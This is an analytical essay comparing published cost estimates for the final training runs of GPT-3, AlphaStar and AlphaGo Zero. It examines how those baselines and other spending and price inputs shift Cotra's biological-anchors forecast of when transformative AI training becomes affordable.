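Public estimates for the final runs of GPT-3, AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero range from $0.7 million to $35 million. At 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the rate used in Cotra's baseline, each run would have cost between $1.0 million and $2.4 million. The runs used similar amounts of computation, so most of the spread comes from what the estimators assumed about chips and prices.

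### One rate for all three runs

| Run | Lowest public estimate | Highest public estimate | Cost at 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | Value the hardware lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $0.7 million, Epoch AI, 2023 | $12 million, Cottier, 2022 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |
| AlphaStar | $1 million, Cotra, 2020 | $3.2 million, The Register, 2019 | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| AlphaGo Zero | $1.5 million, Epoch AI, 2023 | $35 million, Dan Huang, 2018 | $1.2 million | $0.3–0.4 million |

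The table omits two higher figures. Last Week in AI suggested that GPT-3 could have cost $20 million but gave no calculation. *α^α-Rank* estimated $244 million for AlphaStar, but probably counted every saved player as a learner.

At Cotra's rate, the most expensive run costs 2.4 times as much as the cheapest. This is also the ratio of their FLOP totals, because each cost is the run's FLOP total divided by the same number. The column therefore shows the relative sizes of the runs, not what anyone paid. The rate is a 2020 price for V100s, but DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on TPUs in 2017.

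AlphaGo Zero's place in the ranking depends on which FLOP total is used. In a spreadsheet that Epoch AI discusses, Cotra and Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the run cost $2.8 million. They used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so their total must have been about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, twice OpenAI's figure. At Cotra's rate, a run of that size would cost $2.6 million, slightly more than GPT-3. Even so, the costs of the three runs stay within a factor of three of each other.

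### What produces the spread

Six disagreements account for nearly all the differences between the estimates. The table gives the size of each one in a case where it mattered.

| What the estimators disagree about | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| List price or the developer's own cost | GPT-3's V100s at Amazon's highest price, or the value they lost | 7 |
| Number of chips | Four TPUs for each of AlphaGo Zero's training games, or one | 4 |
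| Chip or board | AlphaStar's 384 TPUs as boards of four, or as single chips | 4 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | A V100 at $3.75, or at $1.00 | 3.8 |
| FLOP total | AlphaGo Zero at 3.3 × 10²³, or at 1.6 × 10²³ | 2 |
| Utilisation | V100s at 35% of peak, or at the 20% that OpenAI measured | 1.8 |

When two estimates differ in several ways, the factors multiply, but two of the factors overlap. A V100 lost its owner about $0.50 an hour in value, so the drop from the $3.75 list price to $1.00 already covers more than half of the gap between the list price and the owner's cost.

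Dan Huang's estimate of $35.4 million for AlphaGo Zero is 29 times the $1.2 million at Cotra's rate. Assuming one TPU per game instead of four divides Huang's figure by four, to $8.8 million. If OpenAI's FLOP total is right, that estimate has the boards running at 18% of their peak speed. Assuming a third of peak, as Cotra did, divides the cost by another 1.8, to $4.8 million. Replacing Google's boards at $6.50 an hour with V100s at $1 an hour divides it by four again, to $1.2 million. Only the change in the number of TPUs corrects a probable mistake. The last step uses the price of chips that DeepMind did not use.

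Li's GPU-hours for GPT-3 cost $11.7 million at Amazon's highest price, about ten times the $1.1 million that Epoch AI published for the V100s in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate assumes a faster speed, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The hourly price accounts for a factor of 7.3. Amazon's highest price is 2.5 times Lambda's $1.50, which is 2.9 times the $0.52 cost of owning the card. The two serious estimates for AlphaStar differ by only a factor of three, and price and utilisation explain the whole difference.

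Some of these disagreements can be resolved. AlphaStar's TPUs were boards, and AlphaGo Zero probably used one TPU per game. The hourly price has no single right answer, because a customer and an owner pay different amounts for the same hour. People who agree on every detail of the hardware can therefore still produce cost estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

### Epoch AI's estimates of 2023

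Different people made the estimates above, each with their own method, so a difference between two runs could be a difference between two estimators. In January 2023 Cottier applied one method to 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 in his study for Epoch AI. He started from FLOP totals because developers disclosed enough to estimate those more often than they disclosed the number of chips and days:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per dollar of hardware × utilisation × replacement time)

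Cottier assumed 35% utilisation for every system and assumed that a developer runs each chip for two years before replacing it. A V100 at about $9,030 then costs $0.52 an hour. With a peak speed of 1.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, GPT-3 works out as follows:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (1.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 2.2 million GPU-hours

2.2 million GPU-hours × $0.52 ≈ $1.1 million

This covers only the cards. Cottier left out servers, networking and electricity, as well as experiments and staff.

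For 48 of his 124 systems, Cottier knew which NVIDIA GPU was used and could base the cost on its price. To cover all 124, he used the average trend across 470 GPUs, in which FLOP/s per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. The trend puts GPT-3 at $0.7 million, the lowest estimate in the first table. This is probably too low, because the 470 GPUs include gaming cards, which give far more FLOP/s per dollar than data-centre cards. The data-centre GPUs in his sample gave on average 2.5 times fewer FLOP/s per dollar than the trend. He trusted the actual prices more for single systems, and the trend more for growth rates because the trend let him use all 124.

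AlphaGo Zero trained on TPUs, so Cottier could only use the trend. He estimated $1.5 million, which made AlphaGo Zero the most expensive run in the data for about four years, until Microsoft and NVIDIA's language model Megatron-Turing NLG at $2.1 million. GPT-3 costs half as much as AlphaGo Zero here but twice as much in the first table, because Cottier used the higher FLOP total for AlphaGo Zero and because, on his trend, a dollar bought less than half as much computation in 2017 as in 2020. The same trend would put AlphaStar at $0.3–0.5 million, depending on its FLOP total.

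The growth rates from this study are more reliable than its individual costs. If two years is the wrong replacement time, every system's cost is off by the same factor and the slope of the trend does not change. But the slope is sensitive to a few early outliers. Costs across all systems rose by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year from September 2015, the start of what Epoch AI calls the large-scale era. Cottier got 0.58 when he started two years later, which excluded AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors. Overestimating AlphaGo Zero's cost therefore also means underestimating how fast costs rose afterwards.

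### How wrong could the 2023 figures be?

Cottier gave each estimate a 90% interval from one fifth of the central figure to five times that figure. He got this range by assuming that the hardware price, the FLOP total and the replacement time could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that utilisation could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

He also looked for errors that would push all the estimates the same way. Large buyers probably pay about half of the reported price for GPUs, and prices tend to fall after a chip's release. Together these made his figures too high by a factor of about two. Leaving out electricity, networking and cloud providers' profit made them too low by about the same factor. He therefore concluded that his figures for known GPUs were right on average.

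He doubled his own estimates because other people's were much higher. His final estimate for a run was twice his figure for the actual GPU, with an interval from 0.4 to ten times that same figure. For GPT-3, that means $2.2 million, with a range from $0.4 million to $11 million.

Cottier's doubling is hard to justify by his own reasoning. The higher estimates that prompted it were rental prices, which he argued in the same study were at least twice what a developer would have paid. His doubled figure for GPT-3 is close to later estimates, but that is because the V100s ran at 20% of their peak speed, not the 35% he had assumed.

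Cottier's treatment of AlphaGo Zero has a similar problem. He inferred that the training run probably cost at least half of Hassabis's reported figure of $35 million for the hardware. But he also assumed that hardware lasts two years, and the 40-day run took up 5.5% of that time. Even if the run had tied up all $35 million of hardware for the full 40 days, it would have used up $1.9 million of the hardware's value, which is close to his original estimate of $1.5 million.

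### The 2024 method

Epoch AI now refers readers of the 2023 study to its newer work on training costs, in which Cottier and colleagues changed the method. They counted chip-hours wherever possible, added the cost of servers, networking and electricity, and assumed that hardware loses value gradually from the day it becomes available. They kept only the 41 systems that were among the ten largest by computation when they came out. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices.

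Their formula for the hardware is:

cost = value of an installed chip when training starts × chip-hours × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

A year has 8,760 hours, and at their rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, a chip loses value at an annual rate of 0.32 times its current value.

For GPT-3, they list a V100 at $11,458. The server multiplies this by 1.69 and the network by 1.23, which brings each installed chip to about $23,800. They assume that buyers receive a GPU 90 days after its release, and that a developer publishes 60 days after training ends. By those rules, the V100s were about 1.7 years old when OpenAI started training, and were worth about $13,700 each. Each lost $0.50 an hour, so with the GPU-hours from Patterson and colleagues:

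3.55 million GPU-hours × $0.50 ≈ $1.8 million

Electricity adds about $90,000. The result agrees with the $1.8 million that Cottier and colleagues' figures imply for the final run. The paper puts the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million and assumes that development takes 2.2 times as much computation as the final run.

The estimated hourly cost has hardly changed from the 2023 figure of $0.52 because the revisions cancelled out. Including servers and networking roughly doubles the price of a chip, but GPT-3's chips had already lost over 40% of their value, and the new depreciation rate is slower than the earlier assumption of replacement after two years. GPT-3's estimate rose from $1.1 million to $1.8 million because the run took 3.55 million GPU-hours at the measured speed, compared with the 2.2 million Cottier had previously calculated.

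Cottier and colleagues estimate that TPUs of every generation are worth about $5,000 each. A third-generation chip loses $0.27 of its value an hour at 14 months old, roughly the age of AlphaStar's chips, so AlphaStar's 1.6 million chip-hours cost about $0.44 million. AlphaGo Zero's first-generation chips date from 2015 and had lost half of their value by mid-2017, so each cost $0.20 an hour. At that rate, 1.4 to 1.9 million TPU-hours cost $0.3–0.4 million. Even at four TPUs per game, the run would have cost DeepMind about $1.1 million by this method, a thirtieth of the famous figure.

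On this basis GPT-3 cost four to six times as much as either DeepMind run. GPT-3 used more computation, and OpenAI trained it on chips whose price includes NVIDIA's profit. Google's manufacturing cost for its own chips includes less profit for other companies, but it leaves out what Google spent to develop them.

### Testing the 2024 figures

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for GPU-trained models and 0.2 to 5 times for TPU-trained models. The largest uncertainties are the chip-hours, which they think could be off by a factor of three, and the price of a TPU, which could be off by a factor of four. Both intervals are averages over all the models. GPT-3's chip-hours are known well, so its interval should be narrower. AlphaStar's chip-hours are also known now that the question of chips or boards is settled, but the uncertain price of its TPUs means its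 cost could still be between about $0.1 million and $1.8 million.

The choice of depreciation rate matters much less. Average costs fell by 15% when Cottier and colleagues used a rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, and rose by 10% when they used 0.18. Faster depreciation uses up a larger share of a chip's value during the run, but it also means the chip was worth less when the run began.

For two models they could compare their estimates with costs that the developers had reported. Both are language models about the size of GPT-3.

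| Model | Cost from the developer's records | Estimate at cloud prices | Estimate from depreciation and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, from Meta | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM, from an open research collaboration | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |

Meta's figure is 793.5 hours at the $2,500 an hour in its training log. Cottier and colleagues estimated BLOOM's cost as 37% of the project's grant of about €3 million, because the final run used 37% of the project's energy. The depreciation estimates are lower than these figures, by a factor of 2.8 for OPT-175B and 1.5 for BLOOM. This is weak evidence against the method, because $2,500 an hour is probably a rental charge, which should be higher than an owner's cost. But no developer has published an owner's cost that could test the method properly, so the last column of the first table is better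 read as a low estimate than as a central one.

Cloud prices were on average twice as high as the depreciation estimates, while the list prices for GPT-3 and AlphaStar are about seven times as high. For the averages, Cottier and colleagues used the rate for a three-year commitment wherever they could find it, because the custom quotes they requested from cloud providers were often well below list price. At Lambda's $1.50, GPT-3's rental cost is three times the depreciation estimate.

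Costs grew at almost the same rate on both price bases, 2.4 times a year using depreciation and 2.5 times using cloud prices. TPU prices affect the growth rate more than the choice between renting and owning does. Without the TPU-trained models, costs on the depreciation basis grew about threefold a year.

### From the final run to the whole project

All the figures so far leave out experiments, failed runs and staff. In 2020 Cotra estimated that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. That would make sense, because a developer can afford a hundred trial versions of a model that costs $50,000 to train, but not a hundred of one that costs $50 million.

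According to Epoch AI, a note on one cell of Cotra and Davidson's spreadsheet describes a similar allowance. It lowers 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the figure for computation alone, to 10¹⁶ to cover staff, failed experiments and inefficiency. The cell contains 1.2 × 10¹⁷, so the $2.8 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero does not include this tenfold allowance.

Cottier and colleagues estimate, from a handful of cases, that a project needs 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14% to the computation of the large one, so that project used at least 1.14 times as much as its final run. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the final run. About 63% of BLOOM's computation went to smaller models, so its total was 2.7 times the final run. Across Meta's machines, experiments took half as much computation as training.

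Staff costs raise the ratio further. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, including staff equity. At those shares, GPT-3's $4 million of hardware implies a total of $6–9 million, or 3.5 to 5 times the $1.8 million for the final run. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives $140–190 million, again 3.5 to 5 times the $40 million for its final run. The agreement between the two models means little, because Cottier and colleagues assumed the same factor of 2.2 for both. They also guessed the staff costs from the list of contributors, assuming that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model and earned $330,000 a year.

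GPT-3's ratio of project cost to final-run cost was probably already inside the range that Cotra expected for the future. Her higher range fits cheaper models better. T5's final run cost about $0.5 million at list price, and the whole project cost perhaps $8 million, 16 times as much.

### What later spending shows about the ratio

More recent evidence covers whole companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Total spending on research computing was therefore about ten times the cost of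 the final runs at OpenAI, four times at MiniMax and eight times at Z.ai, not counting salaries.

These ratios are higher than the 1.2 to 4 for single projects, partly because they measure something broader. A company's research budget also pays for basic research, generating training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, but when budgets grow quickly, some of the money will have gone to larger models released later still. Chips also usually sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs' share of the FLOP was probably higher than their share of the spending.

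The inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI's $5 billion comes from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter. It includes $2 billion for research, which Epoch AI got by doubling a reported $1 billion that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". If the $1 billion was the full cost for 2024, the ratio falls from ten to about eight. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost of OpenAI's final runs, at about $390 million if we take the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. When Denain and Wu left out the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share fell to 12.2%, which they consider a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models.

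The ratio probably rose at OpenAI after 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5, its flagship model that year, used less computation in its final run than GPT-4.5. This does not fit Cotra's expectation that the ratio would fall as runs became more expensive.

In Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, computing cost Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Those figures include computing used to serve customers, so they are only loosely comparable with the staff shares for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but both suggest that staff cost less than computing.

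AlphaStar's estimated cost depends more on the ratio of total project cost to final-run cost than on any of the disagreements about chips. Multiplying Cotra's $1 million estimate for the final run by her 2020 ratio gives $10–100 million for the whole project, while using GPT-3's ratio gives $3.5–5 million. AlphaStar's earlier versions and experiments are reasons to use a higher ratio than GPT-3's.

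## How does the choice of baseline change the projected spending?

The cost of the largest run in 2020 hardly affects the year in which transformative AI becomes affordable in Cotra's model. It affects that year only through the 2025 spending figure that her spreadsheet starts from. Dividing that figure by ten delays affordable training by less than three years. The growth rate of spending after 2025 has a much larger effect.

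### The spreadsheet's inputs

Cotra's 2020 values, in 2020 dollars, were:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending on the most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 years |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
| Growth of that economy | 3% a year |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years |
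| Highest FLOP per dollar ever reached | 10²⁴ |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the FLOP required | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |

The FLOP per dollar for 2025 is her 2020 figure of 10¹⁷ doubled twice. Multiplying it by the spending gives the largest run that anyone could afford in 2025:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 1,300 times GPT-3's total. Rohin Shah summarised the draft in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. He wrote that Cotra mostly used logistic curves on a logarithmic scale, so each quantity grows at a steady rate at first and then levels off towards a maximum.

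The effect of the baseline is easier to see in a simpler projection, where spending doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling and then grows with GDP. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, the ceiling of 1% of GDP is about $243 billion in 2025. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches the ceiling in about 2042, when the ceiling is about $400 billion. If spending starts at $100 million, it reaches the ceiling in about 2050, at about $500 billion.

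### Two years or two and a half?

Sources differ on Cotra's doubling time. The Alignment Newsletter and the cell in her spreadsheet both give about two years. Hadshar lists 2.5 years and adds that Cotra, who reviewed the comparison, agreed that it made sense to apply the figure from 2025 onwards. In a separate post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar admitted to being a bit confused about how Cotra had arrived at 2.5.

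Cotra's argument supports a two-year doubling time for spending. She guessed that by 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. She thought a large technology company could spend its cash and also borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, which was close to $1 trillion. She expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, so she settled on about $100 billion for the final run in 2040. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 27 months, which she rounded to "about two years".

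Two years is the better doubling time for the period to 2040. The 2.5-year figure may be an average that includes the slowdown near the ceiling, since Hadshar also describes a two-year doubling time that lengthens later, but neither post explains the figure. If spending starts from $1 billion, it reaches the ceiling in about 2047 with a 2.5-year doubling time, instead of 2042. Both dates are before the model's median year of 2052, so the choice makes little difference to the forecast.

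### From 2020 to 2025

The effect of a different 2020 baseline depends on whether the 2025 projection of $1 billion or the growth in spending is held fixed. If the $1 billion is fixed, a different baseline changes only how fast spending had to rise to reach it. If growth is fixed, the 2025 projection changes in proportion to the baseline. The growth can be taken from Cotra's forecast of a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020. Going from $20 million to $1 billion is a 50-fold increase, so projected spending in 2025 would be 50 times the chosen baseline.

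| Baseline in 2020 | Doubling time needed to reach $1 billion by mid-2025 | 2025 spending after 50-fold growth | Year that spending reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (Cotra's AlphaStar) | 6.0 months | $50 million | 2052 |
| $4.6 million (Li's GPT-3) | 7.7 months | $230 million | 2047 |
| $35 million (Dan Huang's AlphaGo Zero) | 12.4 months | $1.75 billion | 2041 |

The last column assumes that spending doubles every two years after 2025.

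Cotra's forecast for 2025 is fixed at $1 billion, so the choice among the three baselines changes only how believable it looks. Spending would need to double once a year to reach $1 billion from the $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and twice as fast from AlphaStar's $1 million. The $35 million is probably a fourfold overestimate, so the baseline that makes the forecast look easiest to reach is also the least reliable.

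If the 50-fold growth is held fixed, the 35-fold range of baselines produces a 35-fold range in projected 2025 spending. A third option is to keep Cotra's six-month doubling time and apply it to the higher baselines, which gives $4.7 billion in 2025 from Li's estimate and $36 billion from Dan Huang's.

The right calculation depends on the reason for believing the $1 billion projection. One of Cotra's arguments for it was about budgets. What Google could afford in 2025 doesn't depend on what AlphaStar cost in 2019, so on that argument the $1 billion should stay the same. Her other argument was based on the recent pace of growth, and there an error in the baseline carries over in full to the projection.

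### After 2025

If the 2025 figure was ten times too high, spending would reach every level below the ceiling 6.6 years later than in Cotra's projection, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at two years each.

Affordable training slips by much less, because the price of computation and the FLOP required are falling in the meantime. Spending contributes half a doubling a year and cheaper computation contributes 0.4. Better algorithms add about a third of a doubling if they halve the requirement every three years. The delay is therefore:

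3.32 doublings ÷ (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.33) doublings a year ≈ 2.7 years

Over Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5 years for algorithms, it runs from 2.4 to 2.8 years.

The delay shrinks once spending approaches the ceiling, because the ceiling is the same for every starting figure. The next table uses the simple version with three-year algorithmic halving. Each row is an amount of computation a transformative model might need with 2020 algorithms. The columns on the right show how many years later that amount becomes affordable if spending in 2025 is lower. Cotra's conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million, and the $35 million forecast came from a 2022 tournament (it is unrelated to the AlphaGo Zero estimate).

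| FLOP required with 2020 algorithms | Affordable, starting from $1 billion | Delay from $300 million | Delay from $100 million | Delay from $35 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 2029 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 10³¹ | 2037 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 10³⁴ | 2046 | none | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10³⁵ | 2051 | none | none | 0.8 years |

The top row is roughly the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute of Cotra's hypotheses. If it's correct, the baseline matters, because a delay of 2.7 years is large for an event due in under four. In this simple version, a run affordable in 2052 would use about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, near the bottom row, so changing the 2025 figure barely moves the median. In Cotra's actual model, spending levels off gradually, so a lower start would still leave spending slightly lower in 2052 and push the median back slightly.

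The doubling time matters more for low starting figures than for $1 billion. If spending starts at $100 million and doubles every 2.5 years, it doesn't reach the ceiling until about 2056, and 10³⁵ FLOP becomes affordable 1.8 years late instead of on time.

All these delays assume that the doubling time stays the same when the 2025 figure falls. Cotra derived the doubling time from spending of $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, so someone could keep the 2040 figure and recalculate the rate. Spending would then have to double every 1.8 years from $300 million, or every 1.5 years from $100 million, and the delay would disappear by 2040.

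The early years account for little of the total probability. With Cotra's inputs, the chance that training is affordable by 2030 is about 8%. She estimated that a hundredfold increase in current spending would raise the five-year probability by seven percentage points, which suggests three or four points for a factor of ten. That is a large share of the probability for someone who mainly wants to know about the next five or ten years.

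### When an error in the price cancels

The sevenfold disagreement about the price of GPT-3's chips does not affect a forecast that uses one price throughout. The run cost $13.3 million at Amazon's highest price, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, and $1.8 million for an owner of the chips, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Multiplying either cost by its FLOP per dollar gives the run's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

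Combining the cost from one baseline with the FLOP per dollar from the other gives the wrong amount of compute. At the owner's FLOP per dollar, $13.3 million would buy 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times what OpenAI used. At Amazon's price, $1.8 million would buy only about a seventh of what OpenAI used. As long as spending is below the ceiling, a projection that starts from the first combination makes training affordable 2.3 years too early, and one that starts from the second makes it affordable 2.3 years too late.

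Cotra's 2022 revision raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 but left her projected spending of $1 billion unchanged. She corrected for the A100 (a factor of 2.5), big companies' discounts (2.5) and higher utilisation (1.5). Together, these corrections raised her estimate by a factor of 9.4, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so the largest affordable run in 2025 grew from 4 × 10²⁶ to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

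Of the three corrections, only the discount changes the price basis. It divides AlphaStar's cost by 2.5 and multiplies FLOP per dollar by 2.5, so the two changes cancel. The other two corrections reflect better chips and higher utilisation, which let a company train a larger model for the same money.

When Cotra applied the discount, the $1 billion should have fallen to $400 million if it was an extrapolation from AlphaStar's $1 million at rental prices. The affordable run in 2025 would then be 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the $1 billion was instead a guess about what companies would be willing to pay, it should have stayed the same, because the discount changes how much computation a budget buys, not the budget itself. The second reading fits Cotra's argument about the resources of Google and its rivals better. It also means that her 2020 spreadsheet combined a budget in a company's own dollars with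 a FLOP per dollar at an outsider's rental price. This understated the affordable computation by a factor of 2 to 3, and the revision corrected the error.

Applying the revision to the old baseline would create a new error. Multiplying AlphaStar's $1 million by the revised 2020 figure of 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times Cotra's estimate of what the run used. Part of that excess comes from the A100, which DeepMind could not have used in 2019.

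Errors in FLOP per dollar also affect the forecast for longer than errors in the baseline. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP, the forecast no longer depends on what a run cost in 2020 or 2025, but it still depends on how many FLOP the budget buys. A 9.4-fold increase in FLOP per dollar makes a given training run affordable 2.6 years earlier while spending is growing quickly, and 4.2 years earlier after spending reaches that ceiling, when only cheaper chips, better algorithms and GDP growth can make up the difference.

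### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 were experts in subjects related to those risks. Some questions were close enough to the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet that Hadshar and the institute could enter the answers there. Thirty-one or thirty-two superforecasters answered each of the three main questions.

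The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion. Hadshar calculated a doubling time of 8.4 years from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. The columns headed "aggressive" and "conservative" combine the forecasters' extreme values on every question.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, median | Aggressive | Conservative |
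|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 years (Hadshar: 2.5) | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
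| Chance affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Chance affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Chance affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The median moves by about 40 years. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending accounted for more of this than any other input, followed by the price halving time. A rough calculation of the computation affordable in 2050 shows why. On Cotra's inputs, with a two-year doubling time, spending in 2050 is at the ceiling of about $510 billion and buys 2.1 × 10³² FLOP. Replacing her inputs with the tournament's, first one at a time and then together, has these effects:

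| Tournament value | Affordable computation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| $35 million in 2025 | 2.5 times lower |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 65 times lower |
| Price halves every 4.1 years | 15 times lower |
| 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 1.75 times higher |
| All four | 16,000 times lower |

The choice of baseline matters most if spending grows slowly. The 2025 figure differs from Cotra's by a factor of 29, but most of that difference is gone by 2050, because spending that doubles every two years has almost caught up with the ceiling. (With the 2.5-year doubling time in Hadshar's table, the first row would be 14 times lower.) The four changes together lower the total far more than you would expect from the separate rows. If spending doubles only every 8.4 years, it never comes near the ceiling. It is about $275 million in 2050 and $17 billion in 2100, when 1% of GDP would be more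 than $2 trillion, so the full 29-fold difference in the starting figure remains for the rest of the century.

A factor of 16,000, about four orders of magnitude, takes only 26 percentage points off the chance by 2050, because Cotra's requirement spans 22 orders of magnitude and only a small part of the probability lies in any one of them. Faster algorithms also made up some of the loss. But she limited the improvement to a factor of 1,000 for the anchor with the largest weight in her model. Algorithms would achieve much of that by 2050 even at her slower rates, so the tournament's faster rate can add only about a factor of three.

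### How far to trust the tournament's inputs

The 8.4-year doubling time is a single rate drawn through two points, so it doesn't show that the forecasters expected spending to grow faster before 2030 than after. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who reviewed the comparison, gave the tournament's 2030 figures in a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, after someone had corrected an earlier misreading. The median was $100 million and the 95th percentile was $250 million. Growth from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030 means a doubling about every four years, whereas the spreadsheet's rate gives only $57 million for 2030. The same rate implies a 2050 forecast of about $300 million, which is Cotra's conservative figure for 2025. The forecasters therefore expected spending to double only about once every 12 or 13 years after 2030.

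Some of the differences arise because the two sides answered different questions. The forecasters predicted a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar allows for the discounts that big companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap between that figure and the forecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷, but a discount of two to three times still leaves a factor of about two to three unexplained. Some teams also judged future spending by GPT-3's $4.6 million, which is a rental cost, so the substitution probably mixes two price bases in one spreadsheet. This flaw is small in a forecast whose other changes add up to a factor of thousands.

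The algorithm question was about classifying images, where researchers can work directly on reducing computation. Cotra had raised her own halving times to allow for this. Hadshar tested a similar adjustment by lengthening the forecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, which hardly changed the results.

The experts' answers tended to be about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the two groups' answers produced similar probabilities. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs led to a higher probability than hers, 51% by 2050.

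Hadshar also warns against reading the 20% as the forecasters' opinion. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median was a 3.75% chance of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They evidently didn't accept the model, or didn't believe that affordable computation would be enough.

In her own post, Hadshar assumed spending of $650 million in 2025, halfway between Cotra's conservative and main forecasts, and lengthened the doubling time to three years. She largely ignored the tournament's spending forecasts because she estimated that GPT-4 had already cost more in 2022 than the tournament's forecasts for 2024. Her result was a 53% chance by 2050, higher than Cotra's 46% even though she assumed lower spending and slower growth. The increase came from her using about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for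 2025, 15 times Cotra's 2020 value, and halving the compute requirement every 1.3 to 2.3 years.

### Uncertainty outside the spending inputs

Cotra entered a single number for each of the trends in prices, algorithms and spending, and a full probability distribution only for the FLOP required. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final distribution therefore omits the uncertainty about these trends and should be wider. The post is most critical of the hardware price forecast, which it gives an 80% chance of being too optimistic. One analysis found that prices had halved about every 3.5 years in the preceding decade. In the simple version, with spending unchanged, a halving time of 3.5 years delays reaching 10³⁵ FLOP by 4.4 years, while dividing the 2025 spending by ten does not delay it.

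Making the inputs uncertain would push the dates later but, as a reader of that post pointed out, would also make very early dates more likely. An uncertain 2025 figure would mostly affect the early part of the distribution, where a factor of ten still shifts the date by 2.7 years.

Cotra tested her assumptions together. According to the Alignment Newsletter, she thought the earliest plausible median was 2040 and the latest 2080. The tournament's inputs give a median of about 2090, which is later than that range.

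Kokotajlo argued that all of this matters less than the distribution of FLOP required, which is more subjective than any other input. He wrote that if he kept Cotra's other inputs but used a distribution he considered reasonable, the median would be around 2030. Hadshar agreed that the distribution matters more, but replied that for anyone who accepts Cotra's version, the spending and price inputs move the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

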